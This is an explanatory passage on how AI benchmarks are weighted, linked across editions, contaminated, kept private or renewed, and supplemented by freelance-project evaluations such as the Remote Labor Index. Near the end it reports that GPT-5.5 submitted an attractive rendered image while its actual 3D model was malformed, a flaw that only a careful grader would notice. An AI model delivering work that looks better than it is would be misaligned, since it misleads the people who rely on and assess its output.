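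They found that the more the tests disagreed about the order of the models, the more the search could change the overall ranking, with a correlation of 0.96. The search reversed 12% of the pairs of models on SuperGLUE, whose tasks are similar to each other, and 54% on an early version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, whose six tests were more varied. Even when at least half of each test's answers stayed intact, so that no test could count more than twice as much as another, one of the leaderboard's top 100 models moved about 45 places.

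These are worst cases, and part of the trade-off is arithmetic. If every test ranks the models in the same order, no choice of weights can change the combined ranking. The trade-off is still awkward for a general measure, because such a measure needs varied tests, and with such tests the ranking depends most on the weights.

The rule for combining scores also affects how easily a developer can cheat by training on the tests. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko and colleagues calculate how many tests a developer would have to train on to put a given model first overall, assuming that the model then comes first on each of those tests. Among 22 models on MMLU's 57 subjects, the median was 16 subjects when they ranked models by average score and 44.5 when they ranked them by mean win rate. On BIG-Bench Hard's 24 tasks, the medians were 13 and 22. Large gains on a few tests can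 raise an average a lot, but first place on a test earns the same win rate whatever the margin. Mean win rate is therefore harder to rig this way, although adding models to the comparison can change its ranking more easily.

### How item response theory links different tests

Averages are misleading when models have taken different tests. Developers stop reporting saturated benchmarks and start reporting harder ones, so an old model and a new one may have few tests in common. Item response theory, which researchers developed for educational testing, handles this by estimating the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together. Its basic formula is

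P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is the item's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. With a = 1, it is 73% for a model one unit above the difficulty, 88% for a model two units above it, and 27% for a model one unit below.

The same formula can describe a whole test instead of one item. Suppose that a = 1 for three tests and that two models have these scores:

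| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 73% | 50% | not taken | 61.5% |
| Newer model | not taken | 73% | 27% | 50% |

The older model has the higher average only because it took an easier test. Its scores imply that its ability is one unit above the difficulty of Test 1 and equal to that of Test 2, so Test 2 is one unit harder than Test 1. The newer model's ability is one unit above the difficulty of Test 2 and one unit below that of Test 3. It is therefore one unit more able than the older model, and Test 3 is two units harder than Test 2. The formula also predicts scores on the tests the models didn't take, giving 88% for the newer model on Test 1 and 12% for the older model on Test 3.

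This depends on Test 2, which links the two models, and on the assumption that the three tests measure the same ability. The assumption fails for a model that is good at law and bad at mathematics, because no single θ predicts both scores.

A test also gives the most information about models whose ability is close to its difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a LessWrong post, explains that a test whose items are about equally hard separates similar models well, but only within a narrow range. A test whose items vary widely in difficulty covers a wider range, but its results are noisier because it has few items at each level.

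ONEBench, which Ghosh and colleagues introduced in 2024, pools individual items from many benchmarks. A user picks the items relevant to an ability, and a statistical method ranks the models using the available results. Ghosh and colleagues report that the rankings hardly changed when about 95% of the results were missing. Pooling makes it easier to build a test for a specific purpose, but it doesn't resolve Raji and colleagues' objection, because the pool contains only what earlier benchmark makers chose to include.

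### Two indices in use

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the formula to whole benchmarks. It combines 41 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Epoch AI wrote with Google DeepMind researchers. The index includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Epoch AI estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope (the a in the formula) at the same time, and publishes a 90% interval for each model.

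The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The same number of points can mean different changes in score on different benchmarks. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. Going from an expected score of 20% to 80% therefore takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. In early 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points. If a model scored 50% on both tests, a model 8 points ahead of it would be expected to score about 65% on WeirdML and 84% on ARC-AGI.

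In the ECI, a benchmark has more influence on a model's estimate if it has a steep slope, little noise and a difficulty close to the model's level. Nobody sets these weights by hand, but Epoch AI does decide which benchmarks to include. It notes that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field. New results, including those from added models, can also change the estimates for models that nobody has retested, because Epoch AI fits all the data together.

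The company Artificial Analysis chooses its weights directly. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index, which gives four categories 25% each:

| Category | Test | Weight | Type of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | Preparing files for long business projects |
| | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Completing workflows in simulated business apps |
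| | GDP.pdf | 5% | Answering questions about long professional documents |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Changing the code of open-source projects |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Working at the command line |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Doing scientific work at the command line |
| | CritPt, hard subset | 10% | Solving research problems in physics |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 15% | Recalling facts without making them up |
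| | HLE-Diamond | 10% | Answering questions from Humanity's Last Exam |

AA-Briefcase scores models with an Elo rating, which depends on how a model compares with others and so could change whenever a new model arrives. To anchor the scale, Artificial Analysis sets GPT-5.5 at medium effort to 1,000. It converts each rating to a share of full marks with the formula (Elo − 500)/2,000, so GPT-5.5 gets 25% of the marks for this test. Every 100 Elo points are worth 0.75 points on the index. Artificial Analysis freezes a model's result when it joins the index, so later models don't change its total.

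Some of the tests are small. The CritPt subset has 40 problems, so each is worth 0.25 index points, about 75 times as much as each of the 3,000 AA-Omniscience questions contributes through accuracy. By the usual formula for a proportion, the choice of items in the eight tests other than AA-Briefcase gives the index a standard error of up to about 1.5 points, so a two-point gap between models could easily be due to chance.

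Graders change too. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the index's grading models in August, scores rose slightly, although the rankings stayed largely the same.

Weighting the four categories equally is a judgement about what matters. The open-weight model Mistral Large 4 has a total of 26.0, and the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka lists the scores behind it as 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for the general category. If knowledge work counted for 70% and the other categories for 10% each, the total would be about 35. With 70% for science, it would be about 18. A company that wants help with office documents should not rely on the same total as a physics laboratory.

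Nathan Lambert, who works on the Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, argues in the newsletter Interconnects against averaging the scores from an evaluation suite when presenting those models. He points out that the best models have very similar averages, which can hide a large difference on one test. Another option is to publish several indices. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indices for professions such as law and finance, which weight each capability by how often it comes up in that field's work. The finance and accounting index gives 30% of its weight to carrying out multi-step tasks and 25% to business knowledge.

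### Does one factor explain the scores?

The choice of weights would matter much less if models that did well on one test did well on all of them. In the equal-training study from the previous section, one component explained most of the variation in scores. In Kearns's data, too, models that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. The average correlation between pairs of tasks was 0.64, and the lowest was 0.11.

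Researchers have compared this pattern with human intelligence tests, where people who do well on one part tend to do well on the rest. According to Kearns, Ilić and Gignac (2024) used a factor model, which explains scores by a few hidden quantities, and identified an "Artificial General Ability". In its simplest form, the model is

score on test i = loadingᵢ × factor + errorᵢ

where the loading shows how strongly the test reflects the factor. The error term allows for flaws in a single test, so the factor captures only what the tests share.

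Kearns, who also worked on the review of 445 benchmarks, argues that this general factor is mostly a stand-in for model size. Age could produce a similar factor in schoolchildren. Among children aged 5 to 16, reading, arithmetic and long jump results would all be correlated, because older children tend to do better at all three. Among ten-year-olds, the correlations would be much weaker, and few people would conclude that reading and jumping depend on one ability. In the equal-training study, different benchmarks agreed far less about models of similar size, which is consistent with Kearns's argument.

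Kearns fitted a standard five-factor model and found that one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that all five explained. This factor was related to the logarithm of the number of parameters (R² = 0.47). Kearns then built a "structured capabilities model", which treats a language model's size as a cause of its capabilities and, as in item response theory, relates capability to score with an S-shaped curve. In this model, the largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns interprets them roughly as simple counting and parsing, reasoning with some feel for meaning, and keeping track of many steps, and concludes that the single general factor was illusory.

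The results don't fully support that conclusion. Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped relation but without model size, and its largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as before. The S-shaped relation therefore seems to have split up the dominant factor, and adding size made little difference. The model also allows its factors to be correlated, so they could still have a common cause. Size explains only part of the correlation between tasks, which still averaged 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of size. Kearns's model predicted left-out tasks slightly better than the older method, but the difference was not statistically significant.

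Together, these studies give good evidence that a few numbers can summarise scores on many short tests. They don't establish that there is exactly one underlying ability or explain why the scores rise together.

### Other causes of a common factor

Test material in the training data could produce a common factor even if models had no general ability. Suppose 20 tests measure 20 unrelated abilities, and each model's score on a test is its ability plus a bonus that depends on how much of the test was in its training data. A developer who filters carelessly leaves in material from every test, so each model gets the same bonus on all 20. If the bonuses vary between models as much as the abilities do, any two tests will have a correlation of 0.5, and the first component will explain (1 + 19 × 0.5)/20, or about 53%, of the variation.

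ERNIE shows that one model's training data can contain several test sets at once, though its estimated gains differed greatly from test to test. *How far behind are open models?* hints that the problem might affect a whole group of models. In its comparison of 17 benchmarks, open models were 8 to 10 months behind the best closed models on private tests but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. More exposure to the public tests could explain this difference, but so could subject matter, since the public and private sets contain different benchmarks.

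Item response theory can spread the effect of a leak to models that were not exposed to the leaked items. In the earlier example, suppose that the newer model scored 73% on Test 2 only because of leaked answers and would otherwise have scored 50%. Its true ability is then the same as the older model's, and its clean score of 27% on Test 3 means that Test 3 is one unit harder than Test 2. But the formula does not correct for the leak, so it puts the difference at two units. A third model that takes only Test 3 and scores 50% then appears to be two units ahead of the older model, when its true lead is one. The ECI reduces this risk by requiring several scores for each model and using many benchmarks, but Epoch AI acknowledges that the index can overestimate models whose developers optimise for certain tests.

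Shared training aims can have a similar effect without any leak. Developers use a great deal of reinforcement learning to train models in mathematics and programming, which many benchmarks also test. A company with more money and computing power can improve its models in all of these subjects at once, so benchmark scores would rise together even if progress in one subject did nothing for another. The models do get better at those skills, but that gives no reason to expect them to be better at work that neither the developers nor the benchmark makers had in mind. Models that roughly tie on the ECI have differed clearly at such work.

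The equal-training experiment suggests that preparation does not fully explain the common factor. If unequal practice had created the factor, giving every model the same practice should have weakened it, but it became stronger. However, the experiment could not remove memorised answers, and it gave each model more training on the benchmarks' own subjects. To separate general ability from the other causes, researchers could estimate an index from existing benchmarks and test how well it predicts the scores of similarly sized models on new tasks in fields that developers have not trained for.

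## Would secret or constantly renewed tests keep scores trustworthy?

A model can't have memorised questions that its developer never had. Some benchmark makers therefore keep their questions secret, and others replace them before developers have had much time to train on them. But outsiders can't check secret questions for mistakes or bias, and a score on this month's questions is hard to compare with a score on last year's.

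### Private test sets

*Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) groups benchmarks by how much their makers release: everything, the questions without the answers, data for researchers only, or nothing. Withholding only the answers gives weak protection, because a developer can have experts or a stronger model answer the questions and then train on the results.

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues separate a benchmark's content from its design. The content is the questions, the answer key, and the rules for grading and totalling the results. The design is the ability the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. They would keep the content private and publish the design, much as the College Board does with the SAT, an American university entrance exam. The College Board keeps current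 questions confidential but publishes the exam's specifications and studies of how well scores predict students' later grades. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly tests companies' face recognition software on images it doesn't release and publishes the error rates.

Hosted language models are harder to test in secret, because the developer receives every question. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) would treat a test as leaked once anyone has shared it online or sent it to a model. Many developers let customers turn off prompt storage, but testers still have to trust the company to keep that policy and every colleague who handles the test to use the right setting.

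Treating every such question as leaked is stricter than the known effects of leakage require. But a tester can't find out what happened to a question, so the rule makes sense when a lot depends on the score.

The tester could instead run the model on a private test in a neutral, secure computing environment. Al-Lawati and colleagues describe TRUCE, a system that can do this. The developer must hand over the model's weights (its learned numbers), which companies with closed models are often unwilling to do.

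Hidden files can also reveal their contents indirectly. Sculley and colleagues, who mostly work at Kaggle, a company that runs machine-learning competitions, describe several cases. In a contest to detect signals from extraterrestrial life, the organisers had processed the data one class at a time, so the files' timestamps revealed the answers. In an earthquake contest, a few teams gained an advantage by finding a research paper that described the test data.

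A private test can still expose memorisation of a public one. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which accuracy fell by up to 13% when researchers replaced GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, with a private equivalent. In FACTS Grounding, another benchmark, half the questions are public and the rest are private. If the questions were split at random, the halves should be about equally hard, so a model that does much better on the public half has probably seen it.

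A drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't repeat the private part of the test. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, publishes a leaderboard and some sample questions but keeps the questions in current use private. Readers can see what kind of questions it contains but can't check whether the answer key for a particular private question is right.

### Who controls the secret

Readers of a private benchmark's scores have to trust its owner, who may have a stake in the results. Truong and colleagues discuss Scale AI, which runs the private SEAL leaderboards and also supplies training data to AI developers. If its training data and its tests contain similar tasks, its customers' models could gain an advantage even if no test questions leaked. This may not have happened, but outsiders can't rule it out because they can't compare the two sets of tasks.

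Developers also pay for tests. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems created by Epoch AI, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI withheld a smaller part to check results independently. This is a sensible safeguard, but a score based on fewer problems is less precise.

Developers can also gain an advantage by testing privately many times, even when the questions keep changing. Truong and colleagues cite a report that Meta tried 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers, and published only the strongest. If all 27 had been equally good, the best score would have been about two standard errors too high on average, through luck alone. A benchmark owner can prevent this by publishing every result or limiting the number of attempts.

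The choice of questions can favour some models without any intention to cheat. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, point out that the makers of Humanity's Last Exam kept only questions that a chosen group of five models had failed. This puts those five at a disadvantage against an equally able newcomer. In an extreme case, if models A and B each solve half of a large pool of questions, but the makers keep only those that A solves and B fails, A scores 100% and B 0%. Outsiders could notice this in a private benchmark only if the owner disclosed how the questions were selected.

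Some secrecy about scoring can encourage developers to work on a wider range of tasks. Truong and colleagues cite economic research in which an evaluator announces two possible sets of task weights but not which one will count. Under certain assumptions, the person being evaluated then spreads effort over several tasks instead of concentrating on one. But if a benchmark owner never reveals the weights, readers can't tell whether a high total reflects good programming or good recall of facts. Publishing the weights after each round would keep most of the benefit and still let people interpret the score.

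### Tests with recent material

LiveBench (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2025) draws many of its questions from recent contests, news articles, datasets and research papers. In one task, a program adds spelling mistakes to the abstract of a new paper, and the model has to correct them without changing anything else. The original abstract is the answer key, so the task needs no human or model grader.

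Each LiveBench update replaces about a sixth of the 1,000 questions, mainly from the oldest and easiest tasks, so replacing the whole test takes roughly six months. The team keeps the newest questions private for a month and then publishes them. About five sixths of the test is public at any time, and very recent training data could include some of it. Abacus.AI, which sponsors LiveBench, also develops language models, but outsiders can check the published questions and answers for signs of favouritism.

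Constantly renewing a test takes continual work. To keep it manageable, White and colleagues planned to maintain 40 to 50 models on the leaderboard and run each on about 200 questions, for up to 10,000 answers a month. By May 2026, *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) had collected results for 58 models on 21 LiveBench datasets. Many fields lack a steady supply of new material with answers that a program can check.

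*Uncheatable Eval* (2026) cautions that a recent publication date doesn't guarantee new content. An exam published this year may contain a problem from an old textbook with the numbers changed. *LiveK12Bench* (2026), which renews its questions from school exams, claims to reduce contamination but not to eliminate it. It compared five models on exams from around June 2025 and from March 2026. All five scored higher on the older exams, with gaps ranging from 3.0 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 7.0 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

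The makers attribute this to contamination, since they matched the two sets by subject and type of material. But exams vary in difficulty from year to year, and the older set had only 358 questions. If those questions happened to be slightly easier, all five models would do better on them, so the five results aren't independent confirmations of contamination. Testing models whose training ended before June 2025 would help separate the explanations, because those models could not have seen either set.

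*Uncheatable Eval* measures how well base models predict newly published text instead of using questions. It needs no answer key, and new text appears every day. The method suits base models better than the assistants people use, because post-training changes how a model predicts ordinary text.

### Questions written by a program

A program can generate a new test whenever someone needs one. For example, it could use this template and choose the numbers at random:

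*A train leaves the station at noon travelling at S miles per hour. How far has it gone by H pm?*

The answer is S × H miles. With whole-number speeds from 30 to 90 and times from 1 to 9 pm, the template gives 61 × 9 = 549 questions. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same test. A tester can publish the program in advance, pick a seed after the models are finished, and publish the seed with the results so that anyone can recreate the test. Comparing a model's scores on old, published seeds with its scores on new ones also shows whether it has memorised the published questions.

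Generated tests therefore largely avoid the choice between keeping questions secret and letting others check them, but they work only where a program can write both the questions and the answers. LiveBench uses them for logic puzzles and some mathematics. A developer can also run the public program to produce unlimited practice material. A model that has learned to multiply S by H will pass all 549 train questions, but its score will not measure how well it solves other kinds of problem.

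Programs can leave clues too. In the contest about extraterrestrial signals, the organisers inserted artificial signals into real telescope recordings and carefully matched their averages. But their code stored the artificial signals with less numerical precision, and that tiny difference was enough to identify them.

### One-off competitions

Sculley and colleagues argue that testers should choose a test nobody could have seen over one that others can repeat exactly, if they can't have both. They would repeat the procedure instead of the questions by holding a series of competitions, each with new tasks. All entrants attempt a task at the same time, so no model benefits from an earlier leak. On Kaggle, entrants can submit their models to run on computers with no internet access, which keeps the questions from reaching any developer.

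Some competitions go further and use answers that don't exist when the entries close, so a model can't have memorised them. In CAFA 5, 1,625 teams predicted the functions of proteins, and the organisers waited months for laboratories to publish the real functions. The organisers of the Konwinski Prize applied the idea to SWE-bench. They froze the submitted models for three months and then tested them on GitHub issues that programmers reported in the meantime.

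Of the designs here, this one protects best against memorised answers, but each result applies only to one set of entrants on one date. Anyone adding a model released a month later has to use questions that are now public. Companies with closed models also can't enter an offline contest without handing over their weights. Such a competition would therefore be little help to a buyer comparing the leading commercial models.

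The case for competitions comes from Kaggle, which hosts them and belongs to Google, a developer of language models. Still, Sculley and colleagues acknowledge the weaknesses, and their examples of leaks come from Kaggle's own contests. They also cite research finding that public leaderboard rankings in Kaggle competitions closely matched rankings on hidden data, despite thousands of entries. Those contests used conventional machine learning, so the result doesn't show that language model rankings would stay reliable if answers leaked.

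### PeerBench and recorded commitments

Wohnig and colleagues propose PeerBench, in which many independent testers, called validators, write secret tests and check one another. The system relies on hashes. A hash function turns a file into a short string of characters, and changing even one word in the file produces a completely different string. Publishing the hash of a test therefore fixes its contents without revealing them. A round lasts about a month:

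1. Each validator writes a private test and publishes its hash.
2. The validator runs the registered models on the test and publishes hashes of their answers.
3. A public source of random numbers selects some questions, and the validator reveals them along with the models' answers.
4. Other validators check the revealed material against the hashes and rerun those questions.
5. At the end of the round, validators publish everything and retire the questions from scoring.

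Validators also put down a deposit, which they can lose for misconduct. They rate the quality of one another's tests, and higher-rated tests count for more in the models' scores. Only models released before the validators write the questions can take part, so training on the published tests can't help in the same round.

The random check strongly deters validators from inventing results. If a validator falsifies the answers to 10 of 100 questions and the random source selects 20 for inspection, the chance of selecting at least one false answer is about 90%. But language models often answer differently when run again, so a mismatch isn't proof of fraud, and the reviewers need to allow for ordinary variation.

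Hashes don't show who saw the test beforehand. A validator could send the questions to a friendly developer, publish a valid hash and run the test honestly. Wohnig and colleagues expect other validators to notice if a model does unusually well on one validator's test, but a model might also do well because that test covers its strongest subject. They have built a prototype but leave several problems for later work, including how to make scoring resist collusion and how to reuse good questions. Writing new tests every month would be expensive, and they suggest paying for it with submission fees and public funding.

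### Releasing tests that models can use but not learn from

Al-Lawati and colleagues want to publish benchmarks in a form that lets a model answer the questions but isn't useful as training data. Most language models are transformers. When a transformer reads a question, it computes sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token at each layer of its network. It stores them in a cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole question for every word of its answer.

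The proposal is to publish this cache instead of the question, along with the correct answer in plain text and one more set of numbers from the last token. A crawler that collected the file would not get a readable question. The model can start answering from the cache, but ordinary training requires the question's tokens, because the model learns by predicting each token from the ones before it.

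A determined developer could probably get around this. Researchers have recovered text from such caches, although their attacks work much less well on several newer designs. A simpler attack is to add an instruction to repeat the question word for word, since the model can continue from the cache as if it had just read the question. A developer could also train the model to produce the published answer after the fixed cache, without recovering the question. Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest adding noise to the cache or withholding the weights of the model that produced it, but withholding the weights would again make testers depend on a trusted owner.

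Every model has its own internal numbers, so a tester also has to translate the published cache for each new model. The suggested methods compare the two models' weights or their responses to a few hundred sample texts. For a closed model, only the developer could do this. Translation errors could lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to its ability, which would make scores harder to compare.

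Storage is a smaller problem. A cache for 100,000 tokens takes up 50 gigabytes with Llama 2 7B, and compression could reduce this to about 350 megabytes. The method suits single questions but not agents, whose later inputs depend on what they have already done. The position paper sets out a research programme, and the method needs to be tested on a whole benchmark, including with deliberate attacks, before anyone relies on it.

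The table compares the six designs.

| Design | Main protection | Main cost | Can it test closed, hosted models? | When can outsiders check the questions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private test set | Questions stay off the public web | Readers must trust the owner | Yes, but the developer receives the questions | Never, or only a public part |
| Recent material | Most questions are newer than the training data | Constant writing and retesting | Yes | After about a month on LiveBench |
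| Generated questions | Fresh questions on demand | Suits few kinds of task | Yes | Once the tester publishes the seed |
| One-off competition | Answers can postdate the models | Later models can't join on equal terms | Not if it runs offline | After the contest, if the organisers publish |
| PeerBench | Validators can't secretly alter tests or results | New tests and reviews every round | Yes | At the end of the round |
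| Unlearnable release | The question text stays unpublished | Translation errors and possible recovery of the text | Only with the developer's help | Only the published samples |

### Comparing scores from different editions

Suppose a model scores 60% on a test, and the makers then replace a sixth of the questions with harder ones, on which it scores 40%. Its total falls to 56.7% although the model hasn't changed. A newer model that scores 58% on the revised test is ahead of it, but looks worse when compared with the older model's published score of 60%.

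The simplest solution is to compare models only within one release of a benchmark. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, gives each release a fixed record of its tasks, websites, code and system images. Corrections go into a new release, and the old record stays unchanged. This prevents accidental comparisons between releases, but comparing old models with new ones then requires rerunning the old ones, which is impossible once a company has withdrawn them.

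Testing experts link two editions of a test with anchor items, which are questions that appear unchanged in both. Suppose model A takes the first edition and model B takes the second. Both score 60% overall, but A scores 60% on the anchor items and B scores 75%. B did better on the questions that both models answered, so the rest of the second edition must be harder. When Hugging Face replaced the tests on its Open LLM Leaderboard with harder ones, scores from the two versions were no longer on a common scale. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) suggests that BIG-Bench tasks, which are partly comparable across the versions, could help restore it.

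Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, in *Growing Pains*, tested anchor questions on results from more than 400 models. When they added a new dataset, they kept the item response theory estimates for the existing anchors fixed, so the old models' results stayed on the same scale. With 100 anchors per dataset, they predicted models' full scores to within 2 to 3 points on average.

That error is larger than many gaps between leading models. The method also needed results from about 100 reference models to work reliably on one of the two collections, and few new tests have results from that many. With 100 questions per dataset, simply averaging a random sample ranked the models almost as well. Its correlation with the full ranking was 0.91 on one collection, against 0.94 for the anchors, and both methods reached 0.98 on the other.

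Anchors also work against the purpose of renewal, because they have to stay in use and so have the most time to leak. Leaked anchors would lead test makers to overestimate both a model's ability and the difficulty of the new questions. Makers could keep the anchors private and replace a few at a time, so that each edition overlaps with the one before. Stanford CRFM's *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (2025) describes adaptive testing, which needs fewer questions because it chooses them to suit each model's level. A private test that used this method would send fewer questions to developers, which would also help limit leaks.

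*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) combines anchors with generated questions. If all the anchors are too easy or too hard for a model, a program searches for new questions that the model passes about half the time, because those give the most information about its ability. A panel of reference models then answers the new questions to place their difficulty on the existing scale. This can extend a test beyond its original ceiling, but the scale depends on the reference models, so leaked questions or unusual strengths in the panel would distort it.

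### Do private tests stay useful for longer?

Akhtar and colleagues also tested whether keeping a test private delays saturation. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of their 60 benchmarks, with no meaningful difference between public and private tests. They advised benchmark makers not to rely on secrecy as a long-term defence.

Only four of the study's 60 benchmarks were private, which is far too few to show whether private tests take longer to saturate. If two of the four were saturated, for example, the true saturation rate for private benchmarks could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

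Their saturation index, exp(−R²), also depends heavily on one choice. R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, s₁ and s₅, divided by the standard error of that gap:

SE = √{[s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)]/m}

Here m would normally be the number of questions, but Akhtar and colleagues use its square root so that a few benchmarks with enormous test sets don't dominate the results.

If the best model scores 81% on a 500-question benchmark and the fifth scores 78%, the gap is 3 points. Using the square root of 500, about 22.4, as the number of questions gives a standard error of 12.1 points, so the gap is 0.25 standard errors and the index is 0.94. Using all 500 questions gives a standard error of 2.6 points, so the gap is 1.18 standard errors and the index is 0.25. Under the study's categories, the benchmark's saturation would be "very high" in the first case and "low" in the second.

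With the study's square root, the fifth model would have to trail by about 7.5 points before this benchmark left the "high" category, compared with 1.5 points if the full number of questions were used. A test can therefore count as saturated in the study while it still separates some of the leading models.

The index also treats the best observed score as the ceiling. Five models that all scored near 30% could make a benchmark look saturated even though most of its questions remained unsolved. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and acknowledge that it is hard to distinguish from saturation in practice.

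Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula gives them smaller standard errors. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than others of similar age, which suggests that careful, difficult questions may matter more than secrecy.

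A saturation index also can't show whether private tests keep leaked answers out of the score, because models can saturate even a perfectly secret benchmark by becoming good at the task. A better study would give models matched public and private questions over several years and check whether their scores on the public ones rose faster.

### Problems that new questions don't solve

A developer can prepare for a secret test by practising on similar public ones. In an extreme case described in *Gaperon* (2025), the developers of a family of English and French models deliberately trained some versions on the test sets of many benchmarks, then tried them on benchmarks they had left out. Some scores rose there too, by up to 17 points on the medical benchmark CareQA, and none of the scores they checked got worse, although the developers had thought new tests might expose the cheating.

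Those models may have learned useful medical facts, the question format or both. Either way, a good score on unseen questions doesn't show that a model had the same preparation as the models it is compared with. Giving every model equal practice could correct for this, but it requires practice questions, which a fully private benchmark doesn't supply. They could come from the retired questions of a renewed test or the public half of a half-public one.

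Secrecy makes grading errors harder to find. Only the owner of a private benchmark can audit its tasks the way OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, and an owner who sells the benchmark or has already published its results has little reason to look for embarrassing mistakes. PeerBench would let everyone inspect the questions after each round, but by then the scores will have appeared. Frequent renewal also leaves less time to check the tasks.

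New questions can repeat old design mistakes. The Konwinski Prize used fresh GitHub issues, but the tests for such issues can reject correct patches, as those in SWE-bench Verified did. A new medical exam leaves out the same parts of a doctor's work as the previous one. The owner of a private benchmark could check for such problems without revealing any questions, by measuring how well its scores predict models' performance in real work and publishing the results, as the College Board does with SAT scores and university grades.

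## What can be used instead of benchmark scores?

New questions can't fix a test that leaves out important parts of the work, so some evaluators look instead at finished work, users' preferences, forecasts, unsolved problems, or the output of people who use AI. This evidence has to meet the same standards as a benchmark score. A buyer needs to know what it measures, whether leaked answers could affect it, whether other testers can reproduce it, and how much it costs.

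### Freelance projects judged by people

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can complete whole projects of the kind clients pay freelancers to do. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues collected 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on the website Upwork (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025). Each project has a brief, any input files, and the work a professional produced. One example in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* is a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a voice-over the client supplies.

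The agent gets the brief and the files. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues had tried grading with checklists, but work could meet every item and still fall below professional standards, particularly in design.

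The professionals spent a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5 hours on each project, so a pass represents far more work than a right answer on MMLU. In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports pass rates of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

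| Agent | Automation rate | Equivalent number of projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% | 99 |

The first results were not enough to rank the six agents tested, because each passed only two to six projects. The standard error for Fable 5.2 is about 3.2 points by the usual formula, so its lead over the two models at 21% is far too large to be chance.

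Some of the progress comes from better scaffolds. The Center for AI Safety gave GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 up to 24 hours per project and access to more than 30 professional programs. It also added a second agent that reviewed the work and sent it back for revision, which improved the results.

Mazeika and colleagues report that the graders agreed 94.4% of the time on whether a project passed. This is weaker evidence than it appears because nearly all the work failed. Two graders who each accepted a random 3% of the projects would agree on 94.2% of them. At a pass rate of 41%, graders choosing at random would agree only about 52% of the time, so measuring agreement again at that rate would be much more informative. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work becomes more complex.

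The graders also compared pairs of agents, choosing one agent's work or calling a tie. They agreed on 56.9% of these comparisons, compared with 33% expected by chance, and chose opposite winners in only 5.9%. These results are better evidence that they applied similar standards.

Grading took 11.4 minutes on average, which is short for a project that took days. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was malformed, which a grader would notice only by opening the model.

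The Center for AI Safety tried replacing the human graders with an AI agent, which it calibrated on four earlier models. This automated judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, two to three times the human figures. It still put both well above the earlier models, and its ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.90. An automated judge could therefore help to track relative progress, but a company that used its pass rates to decide how much work to hand over would greatly overestimate what the models can do.

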